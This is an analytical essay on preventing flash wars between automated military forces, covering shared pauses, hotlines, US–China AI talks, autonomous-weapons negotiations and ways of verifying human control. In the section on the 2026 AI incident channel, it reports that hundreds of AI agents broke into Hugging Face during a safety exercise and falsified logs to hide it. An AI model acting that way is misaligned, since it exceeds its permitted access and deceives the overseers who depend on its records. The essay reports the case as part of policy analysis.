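Fast retaliation also treats malfunctions as cheating. If a faulty drone fires during a pause, an automatic reply ends the pause before anyone can apologise.

The claim that slower forces lose also assumes that faster decisions are nearly as good. Work's question explicitly allowed for bad decisions, but the outcome depends heavily on how bad they are. A defence that fires instantly but wastes half its interceptors on decoys may run out of them before a slower one. Nobody has fought a war between two highly automated forces, so the claim rests on wargames, exercises and analogy.

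A military can also make speed less important by being harder to destroy. In its 1960 introduction to Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Air Force Magazine argued that nuclear forces able to survive an attack don't have to be launched at the first alarm, so they are less likely to start a war because of a false one. An air base could be protected with more runways, scattered aircraft and a larger stock of interceptors. These measures are expensive and won't help a lone frigate much, but unlike faster missiles, they don't give the other side a new reason to hurry.

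### Where halting alone is cheap

Some restraints need no agreement. Scharre argued that a country should keep people in control of nuclear weapons regardless of what its rivals do, because automating a launch is a bad idea in itself. He also argued that the United States would not want biological weapons even if other countries had secret programmes, because the risk of blowback is too high.

In the game, these are cases where halting is always the better choice. Scharre doesn't extend the argument to all autonomous weapons. He expects strong competitive pressure to take people out of the loop in at least some kinds of fighting. He finds the idea of a speed limit on warfare appealing but doesn't know how anyone would impose one.

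Many halts fall somewhere in between, and their cost varies enormously.

| What one side halts | What it risks if the other side continues |
|---|---|
| A weapon that is attacking friendly forces or civilians | Almost nothing, since these attacks don't help it |
| Hacking back at a spy | Some stolen data, if its defenders can still block the intruder |
| A planned strike on a fixed target | Usually a short delay |
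| Attacks on launchers that are still firing | More incoming missiles than its interceptors can stop |
| A ship's defence against incoming missiles | The ship and its crew |

The length of the pause matters as much as what it covers. A ten-minute pause is about 0.3 percent of a two-day ground offensive and less than 2 percent of a ten-hour missile exchange, but it is five times as long as the whole clash in the strait. Timing matters too, because ten minutes at the start of the missile exchange may decide whether the aircraft get off the ground.

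The speed of cyber operations makes an automatic hold more necessary. Holding back a counterattack often adds little risk, because a government can keep blocking an intruder without attacking the intruder's own network. Holding back is riskier if a counterattack is the only way to stop the enemy from shutting down the power grid.

A navy can therefore adopt many halts on its own without switching off its defences. The hard case is a ship whose interceptors are running out while enemy launchers keep firing. Its captain can safely stop shooting at those launchers only if there is good reason to believe that they are about to stop firing too.

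## Arranging a shared pause with a rival

Two governments could give their captains that reason by agreeing, before any crisis, on a shared pause, in which both forces halt at the same time. If a clash lasted hours, people could carry out every step by telephone. If it lasted minutes, most steps would need automatic signals that both sides had arranged in peacetime.

| Step | By telephone | Within seconds |
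|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An officer decides that the fighting has gone far enough | Each ship's computer compares launches and losses with an agreed limit |
| Signal | One headquarters calls the other | The ship broadcasts a coded message |
| Acknowledgement | The other officer agrees | The receiving ship replies with its own code |
| Freeze | The officers name the forces, the area and the starting time | Weapons switch to rules agreed in peacetime |
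| Noticing violations | Officers compare reports and complain | Radars record launches for people to review |
| Resuming | The officers talk again | No automatic version, because people should decide this |

A trigger based on the number of launches is hard to apply because the two navies have no shared count. A simpler rule would start the pause whenever either navy asked for one, for any reason. The navies would not have to agree on the facts, but a losing navy could ask for a pause to bring up reinforcements. To guard against this, the agreement could forbid other warships from entering the area during the pause.

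The signal must come from somebody who can speak for the other side. In November 2008, during the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a hoaxer pretending to be India's foreign minister got through to Pakistan's president and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert.

Acknowledgement raises what computer scientists call the two generals problem. Two parties who communicate over an unreliable link can never both be certain that they will act together, because whoever sends the last message doesn't know whether it arrived. A further reply only leaves the other side uncertain instead. But a captain doesn't need certainty to halt. In the halt-or-continue game, once a pause left both navies' defences on, halting was the better choice if the other navy was more likely than not to halt too.

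A reply to the halt signal helps only if a navy that plans to cheat is less likely to send it than one that plans to halt. Suppose a captain thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other navy will halt. If navies that mean to halt reply 90 percent of the time and cheaters reply 30 percent of the time, a reply raises the captain's estimate to 67 percent. If cheaters always reply, a reply lowers the estimate to about 38 percent. A cheater can send a coded message without giving up any military advantage, so the reply should include a step that does give some up, such as turning drones back where the other navy's radar can see them.

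The freeze has to allow for missiles already in flight. In the strait, a missile launched just before the pause might hit a ship more than a minute into it, so a violation has to be defined as a launch during the pause, not a hit. Crews would still have trouble telling whether a missile was launched before or after the pause began, because they may first see a low-flying missile long after its launch.

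Ending the pause at a fixed time would also be a mistake, because each navy would have a reason to get ready to fire first as that time approached. If the pause instead continued until one side gave, say, 30 minutes' notice, neither could gain much by surprise.

### The call that stopped the fighting in May 2025

India and Pakistan already had a hotline between their armies' directors general of military operations when they fought in May 2025. By India's account, Pakistan's high commission asked at 12:37 p.m. on 10 May for a call. The Pakistani side had technical trouble connecting to the hotline, and the Indian director general was available at 3:35 p.m. The two officers agreed to stop all firing and military action on land, at sea and in the air from 5 p.m.

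The ceasefire came four hours and 23 minutes after the request, and nearly three of those hours passed before anybody was talking. An agreed procedure might have avoided much of that delay by letting a deputy with authority to accept a pause take the call. The last 85 minutes, while the order reached the troops, would be harder to shorten.

The arrangement had most of the parts of a shared pause. The dedicated line and the diplomatic request provided authentication, and the freeze covered everything. The two sides had no joint way of checking violations, so each accused the other that night. But they had already agreed to speak again on 12 May, which gave both a reason to wait. The Indian army later said that the ceasefire had no expiry date.

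A hotline can't make the other side want to stop, and this one didn't help three days earlier. After India's first strikes on 7 May, its director general tried to reach his counterpart to explain them. He later said that Pakistan had brusquely refused and had warned that a severe response was coming.

A hotline also doesn't help with an accident if nobody uses it. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which crossed into Pakistan and crashed there after less than seven minutes. India publicly acknowledged the accident two days later, and Pakistan complained that it should have been told immediately. The missile carried no live warhead and Pakistan didn't retaliate, but Pakistan had to work out what had happened without India's help.

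### The Washington–Moscow hotline

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war, as The Watch recounts. During the crisis, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

The hotline carried written messages over teleprinters. Officials on both sides thought that speaking through interpreters risked misunderstandings, and written text gave leaders time to think. Each government supplied the coding tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other capital, so neither had to reveal the ciphers it used elsewhere. Operators sent test messages every hour.

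The hotline's first serious use came in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake. American carrier aircraft took off towards the ship, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate. Crews on nearby Soviet ships could see the aircraft but had no other way of knowing their purpose.

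That message was believable partly because it came early and the Soviet navy could watch whether the aircraft did what Johnson had said. A denial after an apparent attack is much harder to believe. Navies with automated forces could use a hotline in the same way. The owner of the jammed drone in the strait might have warned the destroyer before the drone came close, if the owner had known the drone's position.

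The hotline connects national leaders, though, and it was never meant to stop ships that were already shooting at each other.

### Rules for ships and soldiers

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships harassed each other by steering too close, and several collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for such encounters. It forbids crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. It also prescribes signals and requires notice of dangerous exercises, usually three to five days ahead. Naval officers from both countries meet every year to review incidents, which keeps most complaints away from politicians.

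The agreement's record is good. Incidents became less serious, although relations between the two governments were also improving at the time. The navies continued their annual reviews after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts stopped. But the rules didn't prevent deliberate confrontations. In February 1988, two Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed.

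The Dangerous Military Activities Agreement of 1989 went further by covering all the armed forces. It deals with accidental border crossings, harmful lasers, interference with command networks, and activity in "special caution areas" that both sides have designated. An annex lists radio frequencies and stock phrases so that a pilot or a tank commander can talk to the other side without an interpreter.

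Its procedure for interference with command networks resembles a small shared pause. One side tells the other that interference is endangering its forces. If the other side finds that its forces are responsible, it must stop the interference promptly. No blame or punishment follows, and a joint commission discusses the matter later. Two countries whose networks were automatically hacking back at each other could use a similar procedure, but they would first have to find out whose software is responsible, which can take far longer than the attack.

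### When Beijing doesn't answer

The United States and China have had a weaker version of the naval agreement since January 1998. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, officers usually meet twice a year to discuss safety at sea and in the air. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, describes it as the two militaries' first confidence-building measure. At the November 2025 session in Hawaii, the officers reviewed typical encounters between their ships and aircraft, according to The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. China also criticised American patrols near its coast there.

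These are meetings about incidents, so they do little during one. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died and the American crew had to land on the island. The American ambassador spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to return calls. In February 2023, shortly after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to China's defence minister, who declined.

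China has also broken off contacts in protest. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled talks between theatre commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the maritime consultations. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing also suspended the military hotline, and that contacts through it remained limited after the two countries agreed to reopen it in November 2023. According to the U.S. Department of War, the defence policy talks resumed in January 2024, about 17 months after Beijing cancelled them.

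Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon policy chief who used to meet a Chinese counterpart twice a year, heard two reasons for this reluctance. As quoted in ChinaTalk's *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read*, she said Chinese officials wanted something in return, such as American silence about Taiwan, and argued that safety rules would encourage the United States to take more risks. Her claim that China has never been willing to discuss such measures is too strong, since the two defence ministries opened a telephone link in 2008 and agreed on rules for encounters in 2014. But the argument about risk deserves a serious answer, because if China thinks American patrols are the danger, it may see the fear of an accident as the only thing that limits them.

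A shared pause should not depend on a communication line that one government cuts during disputes. The Soviet and American navies did better by leaving routine contact to officers, but Chinese officers may have less freedom to talk before Communist Party leaders settle on a position. It would be safer to agree in advance on what ships do when the other side doesn't answer.

### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

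Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modeled on the 1972 naval agreement, in *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 report for CNAS. They were thinking mainly of autonomous ships and aircraft. They wanted to reduce accidents and make it clearer whether a person had intended what a machine did.

The 1972 rules work because captains can interpret them. For example, a ship that shadows another must keep a distance that avoids the risk of collision, but the rules don't give that distance in metres. A captain judges it from the weather, the other ship's movements and experience. Software needs a number or a method for calculating one, so an agreement for machines would have to be more exact, and both sides would have to build it into their code before their ships met.

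Some rules could cover how machines behave around each other, such as how closely a drone may approach a warship and how it should respond to a warning. Countries normally keep secret the conditions under which a machine will defend itself, but they would have a reason to publish some of them. A drone that fires on anything within 500 metres is less likely to start a fight if the other side knows to stay farther away.

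The proposal also includes markings or signals to show that a vehicle has no crew, or how autonomous it is. In the strait, an agreed signal for a lost link might have mattered even more. Civilian air traffic control already uses one in the United States, where an uncrewed aircraft that loses its link can transmit the code 7400 to alert controllers that nobody is steering it. An enemy could fake a lost-link signal to get an armed drone closer, so a destroyer's crew couldn't rely on it completely, but they could still give the drone more time if it was turning away.

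Countries could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as a demilitarised zone or the path of commercial flights. This may be the easiest part to check, because radar can show whether a drone is in a forbidden area without revealing how its software works. A drone's degree of autonomy is much easier to hide than its location, since a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look the same.

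Such an agreement would mainly help prevent the first shot and would do little once several ships were firing. It would still be very valuable, because preventing a stray drone from being mistaken for a missile is easier than any later step of a shared pause. It would also give officers on both sides a regular occasion to ask each other why their machines had behaved strangely.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

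At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither statement defines an incident. By 17 November, no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

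The channel seems meant mainly for AI systems that get out of control, rather than warships. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said future talks could cover protocols for uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside governments. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

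This could still help prevent a flash war between networks. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company, China might take it for an American attack and hit back. A warning with the technical details needed to block the intrusion, received before China noticed it, would be more convincing than a later denial.

But Washington can't warn about an incident it doesn't know about. VOA describes a recent case in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Triolo pointed out that both governments would first have to require AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and then agree on which incidents to pass on. A channel like that could work within hours, or perhaps minutes if technical staff were always on duty, but probably not within seconds.

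The AI dialogue was due in November. On 10 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance it, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. It is unclear whether the delegations for the AI dialogue have met or whether the alert channel is working.

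The talks on AI between the United States and China in Geneva in May 2024 suggest that the choice of delegates matters. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the United States sent mainly technical experts, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Neither group could have settled a trigger alone, because a trigger needs both a technical definition and someone with the authority to accept it.

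### The unfinished military memorandum

The military talks are closer to what a shared pause needs. After the September summit, China announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible" (Xinhua, *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention*, 2026). World Journal reported that China didn't specify in the announcement whether the memorandum would create a new hotline, set procedures for existing ones or define which events require a call, and that Washington had not confirmed it at the time.

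According to people familiar with the talks, the two sides wanted separate channels between their presidents, their defence ministers and their front-line commanders. The commanders' channel would connect the US Indo-Pacific Command with China's Eastern Theater Command, whose area includes the Taiwan Strait. The heads of the two commands met in Canada in late summer 2026. Their channel would be the most useful of the three in a clash at sea, because they are much closer to the ships than a president is.

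Officers from both countries then met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. They discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate but announced no specific agreement. This was probably the fourth meeting of their crisis communication working group, as Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported, since the Pentagon had announced a first meeting in October 2020. UA.News called it the first, but also wrote that it was the first since the September announcement, which may explain the discrepancy. *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), the American account in Newsroom America, calls the meeting annual.

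The memorandum appears to be held up mainly in Washington. The Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much it should cover, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's summary of a South China Morning Post report of 16 November. On 3 December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) still cited that report and mentioned no signature. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December, which gives officials another deadline.

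Even a broad memorandum would have to change decades-old habits. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group in California, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". A line that officers use every week is much more likely to work in a crisis, as the armies of India and Pakistan found despite their technical trouble. The memorandum could require regular test calls at unannounced times and let each side record how long the other takes to answer.

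### Whether a pause could work within minutes

A telephone call would come too late in the strait. The officers need about two minutes to suspect a mistake. Even if the other headquarters answered at once, they might need two more minutes to explain through an interpreter and another two to get orders to the ships. Both ships would run out of missiles well before those six minutes were up. A captain who radioed the other ship directly could perhaps save three minutes, but that would still be too late.

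An automatic signal could be fast enough. Suppose the ships' computers exchanged it and held all attacks on new targets within 20 seconds of the first shot. In the growing exchange with multipliers of 1.3 and ten-second rounds, the fire would reach about three times its opening level, instead of the 540 times it would reach after two minutes.

Machines with different owners already coordinate like this in civil aviation. When two airliners come dangerously close, their collision-avoidance computers exchange radio signals to assign one plane to climb and the other to descend, then alert the pilots, who have about five seconds to react. The system has probably prevented many collisions.

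It failed over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002, when a Russian airliner's computer told the crew to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They followed the controller. The other aircraft's crew followed their own computer and also descended, and 71 people died in the collision. Aviation authorities have since made it clear that pilots must follow the computer. A shared pause would need an equally clear rule about what happens when a ship's computer announces a pause and an admiral orders an attack. If an admiral can override the pause, the computer should at least have to tell the other navy that the pause is over.

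The comparison with airliners is imperfect because both crews want to avoid a collision and regulators make them carry compatible equipment. A navy would be letting its enemy's message restrict its weapons. It might accept this if the message could block only attacks on new targets and left all defensive fire available. It would also want the signalling device to be separate from its other computers, so that the enemy couldn't use the connection to hack the ship or learn how its software works. The Cold War hotline solved a similar problem by using codes separate from each government's secret ciphers.

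None of the agreements described here includes an automatic pause, and the United States and China have not yet finished a memorandum about talking to each other, so an automatic pause between them looks at least several years away. The lost-link signal would be a more realistic start because it doesn't require either navy to hold fire. The two navies could test it with a routine message every hour, as Washington and Moscow did with their hotline, and find out in peacetime how often it fails.

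## Negotiating rules on human control and checking them

A navy can check a lost-link signal every hour, because it notices when a test message doesn't arrive. A promise to keep people in control of weapons is harder to check, but governments have put much more effort into it. American and Chinese presidents have discussed it twice, and most other countries want to negotiate an international agreement on it.

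### What Washington and Beijing have promised each other

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had never made such a statement before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI*. The commitment is narrow because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system mistook sunlight for missiles would still be keeping the commitment, since a person made the decision.

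Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at least by the American account. The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI shouldn't be autonomous "for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent presented these as one agreement, but the second wording, unlike the first, would leave room for AI to take minor military actions autonomously.

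| Case | People involved in "any military decisions" | No autonomy for "major military actions" |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's air defence fires at a missile by itself | Forbidden, unless switching it on counts as involvement | Probably allowed |
| A drone out of contact picks a truck to attack | Forbidden, unless launching it counts | Probably allowed |
| Software hacks back and shuts down a power grid | Forbidden, unless activating it counts | Unclear |
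| AI plans a large missile strike and a general approves it in ten seconds | Allowed | Allowed |

Read strictly, the broad version would ban the automatic modes that American warships have had for decades, so it is hard to believe Trump meant it that way. The narrower version wouldn't have prevented the clash in the strait, because the fighting there grew into a major operation without anyone launching one.

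The Chinese account is vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That is a proposal rather than an agreement, and it doesn't mention the military. Neither does the Xinhua wording that Rediff (2026) printed next to Bessent's. This may mean little, since governments often leave things out of these summaries. But if a Chinese drone attacked an American ship autonomously, Beijing could truthfully say that it had never announced a rule against that.

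Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. "Major" could refer to the number of weapons, the number of people at risk or the kind of target. "Involved" could mean approving each attack or just watching a screen. If watching is enough, the "human monitoring" in the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine would qualify. Neither side has proposed a way to check whether the other is complying.

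### The vote on nuclear command

In Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. These provisions are not binding, and states can report on their policies voluntarily, only as far as national security allows.

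The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

This looks odd because four of these countries had already promised to keep nuclear decisions in human hands. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, has summarised their explanations. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the text overlooked both other nuclear risks from AI and differences in how countries run their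 systems.

The difference in scope probably matters too. The Lima statement is about one decision, while the resolution covers a network of sensors, planning software and radio links. A government can sincerely intend to leave the launch decision to a person and still not want to promise human control over a program that sorts radar tracks, especially as nobody has defined "control" or "oversight" for such a program.

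### Two more years of talks in Geneva

Countries discuss autonomous weapons under a separate treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also sets the failure limits for self-destructing mines. Its 128 members can add a protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict. They last added one in 2003, for unexploded munitions.

On 29 October 2026, the General Assembly's disarmament committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The vote was 163 to five, with Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States against and nine countries abstaining, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. A year earlier, a milder text that only asked the CCW to finish its preparatory work with a view to future negotiations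 had received 164 votes in favour, just one more.

An "instrument" can be a set of voluntary guidelines, so some headlines were wrong to treat this as 163 votes for a ban. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). By early September, just over 70 countries were ready to negotiate from the draft that an expert group had been preparing since 2024, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

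The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with that draft. They decide by consensus, so any one country can block a text. If each of the 128 members had an independent 99 percent chance of accepting a text, all would accept it only about 28 percent of the time. In practice, the objections were more predictable than this calculation assumes. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees, had proposed 30 days of negotiations and a draft protocol by 2028. Most countries supported a binding protocol by that date. The United States wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding text, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day.

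Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how countries weakened the proposal. By Thursday evening, they had put its main provisions in brackets and suggested weaker alternatives, such as "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", though it no longer promised a binding treaty. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both were gone. The countries agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. The expert group can recommend whether the instrument should be binding, and governments will then decide.

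Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Løvold thought that Russia and the United States now had a veto over any move towards binding rules. Nakamitsu is right that a treaty is still possible, but it is hard to see why the two countries would accept in 2028 what they refused in 2026.

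Countries that want a treaty could write one outside the CCW without the objectors, as others did for anti-personnel mines and nuclear weapons. By October 2025, 74 countries had joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of them had nuclear weapons. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might still protect civilians by making the weapons harder to buy and more embarrassing to use. It would do much less to prevent a flash war, which requires two highly automated forces, because the countries most likely to have such forces would probably stay out.

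### Why governments disagree

American officials object partly to international control itself. The United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025, arguing that the newer text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). American diplomats have argued for years that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and that more precise weapons can spare civilians. Hit rates from Ukraine give some support to the claim about precision, but greater accuracy helps civilians only if the target is correctly chosen.

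Russia's foreign ministry called it "premature" to say that the time for restrictions had come, according to Business Standard's *UN-backed talks consider possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* mentions that Russia, which is at war, has reportedly used fully autonomous drones in Ukraine. Accepting restrictions would therefore mean giving up something it already uses.

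China has abstained two years in a row. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls its position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it described them so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. One feature it listed was that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.

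Supporters of a treaty worry that autonomous weapons will spread while diplomats talk. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules, told NPR that even criminal groups can buy or build them, Mother Jones reported. Germany wants to ban weapons that are completely outside human control and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions. But it would also consider a non-binding text if all sides could accept it, according to HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*.

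The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people, and to restrict the rest. The restrictions it has recommended since 2021 include supervision that lets a person intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

Most of this debate is about protecting civilians, which is a different problem from halting a clash. Once the two navies in the strait are fighting, their warships are lawful targets for each other, so the clash could kill hundreds of sailors without breaking any of the proposed rules on who may be attacked. A ban on unpredictable weapons might not help either, because the danger comes from how the two navies' systems react to each other, and lawyers who reviewed each system separately could find it predictable.

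There seems to be some common ground that people should be able to stop autonomous weapons. The Red Cross wants timely deactivation, China considers an unstoppable weapon unacceptable, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already requires that operators be able to switch functions off. A rule that a person must be able to halt every autonomous weapon within a stated number of seconds would be more useful against a flash war than another general phrase about human control, though agreeing on the number would be the hard part.

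### Why human control is hard to check

Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite photographs, and a new silo takes months or years to build. Human control is harder to verify because it depends on software settings and crews' orders. A Patriot launcher looks the same whether it waits for its crew or fires by itself. Even its own crew can lose track of the mode, so a foreign inspector could hardly identify it from the outside.

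The setting can also change faster than anyone can inspect it. A navy could honestly keep people in the loop for ten years, pass every check, and then switch its ships to automatic on the first morning of a crisis, when its rival would most need to know.

Inspecting the software would expose a weapon's weaknesses, such as the threshold at which decoys would make a destroyer hold fire. Even if a navy let its rival read the code, the rival would still have to verify that every ship was running that code and that nobody replaced it after the inspectors left.

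It isn't clear what inspectors would inspect. The Geneva expert group's report of September 2026 describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that together can find, select and attack a target without intervention by the operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that in a modern network this combination can change from one attack to the next. A drone may find the target, a computer hundreds of kilometres away may confirm it, and a ship may fire. Inspectors would need to know beforehand which of these belonged to the weapon.

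The same definition depends on what a weapon can do, not how its crew uses it. This makes checking a little easier, because an automatic mode leaves traces in a weapon's design, while the position of a switch does not. But read literally, the definition covers Patriot and Aegis even when their crews approve every shot. Dozens of countries own defences like these and won't give them up, so any strict rule would have to exempt them, and inspectors would again have to check how crews use them.

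### Records of who decided

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban on autonomous weapons, suggested a partial solution in 2013. A country would record every attack by its remotely controlled weapons, including what the operator saw and commanded. It would keep the recording secret but give an international body a short code calculated from it, known as a hash. Changing a single pixel of the video would produce a completely different hash. If anyone later suspected that a machine had attacked by itself, the country would hand over that one recording, and the body would check whether it matched the hash from the day of the attack.

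Opening a random sample of recordings reveals much less than an inspection, because almost all recordings stay secret. It can also catch violations that nobody suspected. If 50 out of 1,000 attacks had no human decision behind them and inspectors opened the recordings of 50 attacks chosen at random, they would have a better than 90 percent chance of finding at least one violation.

The records could give some idea of whether the operator was thinking about each decision. If an operator approves every target within a third of a second of the computer's suggestion, the approval is a formality. A military could hide this by telling its operators to wait five seconds before approving.

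The weaknesses are fairly serious. A hash proves that nobody has altered the recording since the country submitted the hash, but not that the recording was accurate. A country could leave some attacks out, and inspectors would notice only if they learned of those attacks another way, such as from the victims. It could also refuse to hand over a recording. Drones and ships may be destroyed along with their records, so they would have to transmit the records or their hashes during the battle, when the enemy is jamming the radio.

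More importantly for a flash war, the evidence becomes available after the shooting. In the strait, it would be most useful the following day, when each government has to decide whether the other acted deliberately. The navy whose destroyer shot down the drifting drone would probably want to prove that a computer had misread a radar track, so it would have a reason to keep good records even without a treaty. Its rival should still be careful, because a government that planned an attack could switch its ships to automatic, send a drone into range and then produce a genuine recording of an "accident".

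The Geneva talks haven't got this far. According to HeadTopics, the expert group's September draft contains no provisions on traceability, the ability to reconstruct afterwards how a weapon came to attack.

Research on checking AI agreements has grown quickly, but most of it doesn't address human control of military systems. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND described six largely independent ways to verify rules on advanced AI, using security features in chips, separate monitoring devices, and people such as whistleblowers. Their work concerned AI that runs on thousands of expensive chips in data centres, whereas a drone's guidance software runs on a cheap module, with no data centre to monitor. The methods that rely on people might transfer better, since an officer who knows that the human approvals are fake could report it, though doing so in an authoritarian country would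 be very dangerous.

### Demonstrations, wires and numbers

A navy could invite its rival to watch a weapon wait for a person's approval, but software can behave differently when someone is watching. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution during it. The cars passed the tests for years, although some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides on the road.

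Demonstrations show what a weapon can do much better than what it will never do. If 40 drones turn around within ten seconds of a halt signal, observers know that the drones' owner can recall them. But no number of demonstrations can prove that the drones lack a hidden automatic mode. This is another reason to negotiate rules for stopping weapons, because a country can prove that it has a working stop control without revealing when its weapons fire.

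Physical barriers are harder to fake and slower to undo. To show that its B-1B bombers no longer carried nuclear weapons, the US Air Force welded metal sleeves into the attachment points for nuclear cruise missiles and removed special cable connectors from the weapons bays. Russian inspectors could see the changes for themselves. Governments could similarly ensure that no cable runs from the computers that assess an attack to the equipment that launches missiles, and that only a person turning a key can close the circuit.

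But an inspector who finds one gap in the wiring can't rule out another cable behind the wall, and few governments would let a rival search a launch centre thoroughly. The person with the key may also believe whatever the computer shows. The idea doesn't work for a ship's air defence, where radar has to connect directly to the launcher to fire in time. It could work for the same ship's long-range strike missiles, which can usually wait for a sailor to close a switch.

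Limits on numbers and locations avoid the question of who decides. Two rivals could agree to keep at most 20 armed uncrewed ships each in a region, or to keep armed drones at least ten kilometres from each other's vessels. Satellites can count the ships, and radar can watch the boundary. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes to cross ten kilometres, which gives officers time to call each other. The buffer is almost useless against a missile, which covers the same distance in about half a minute.

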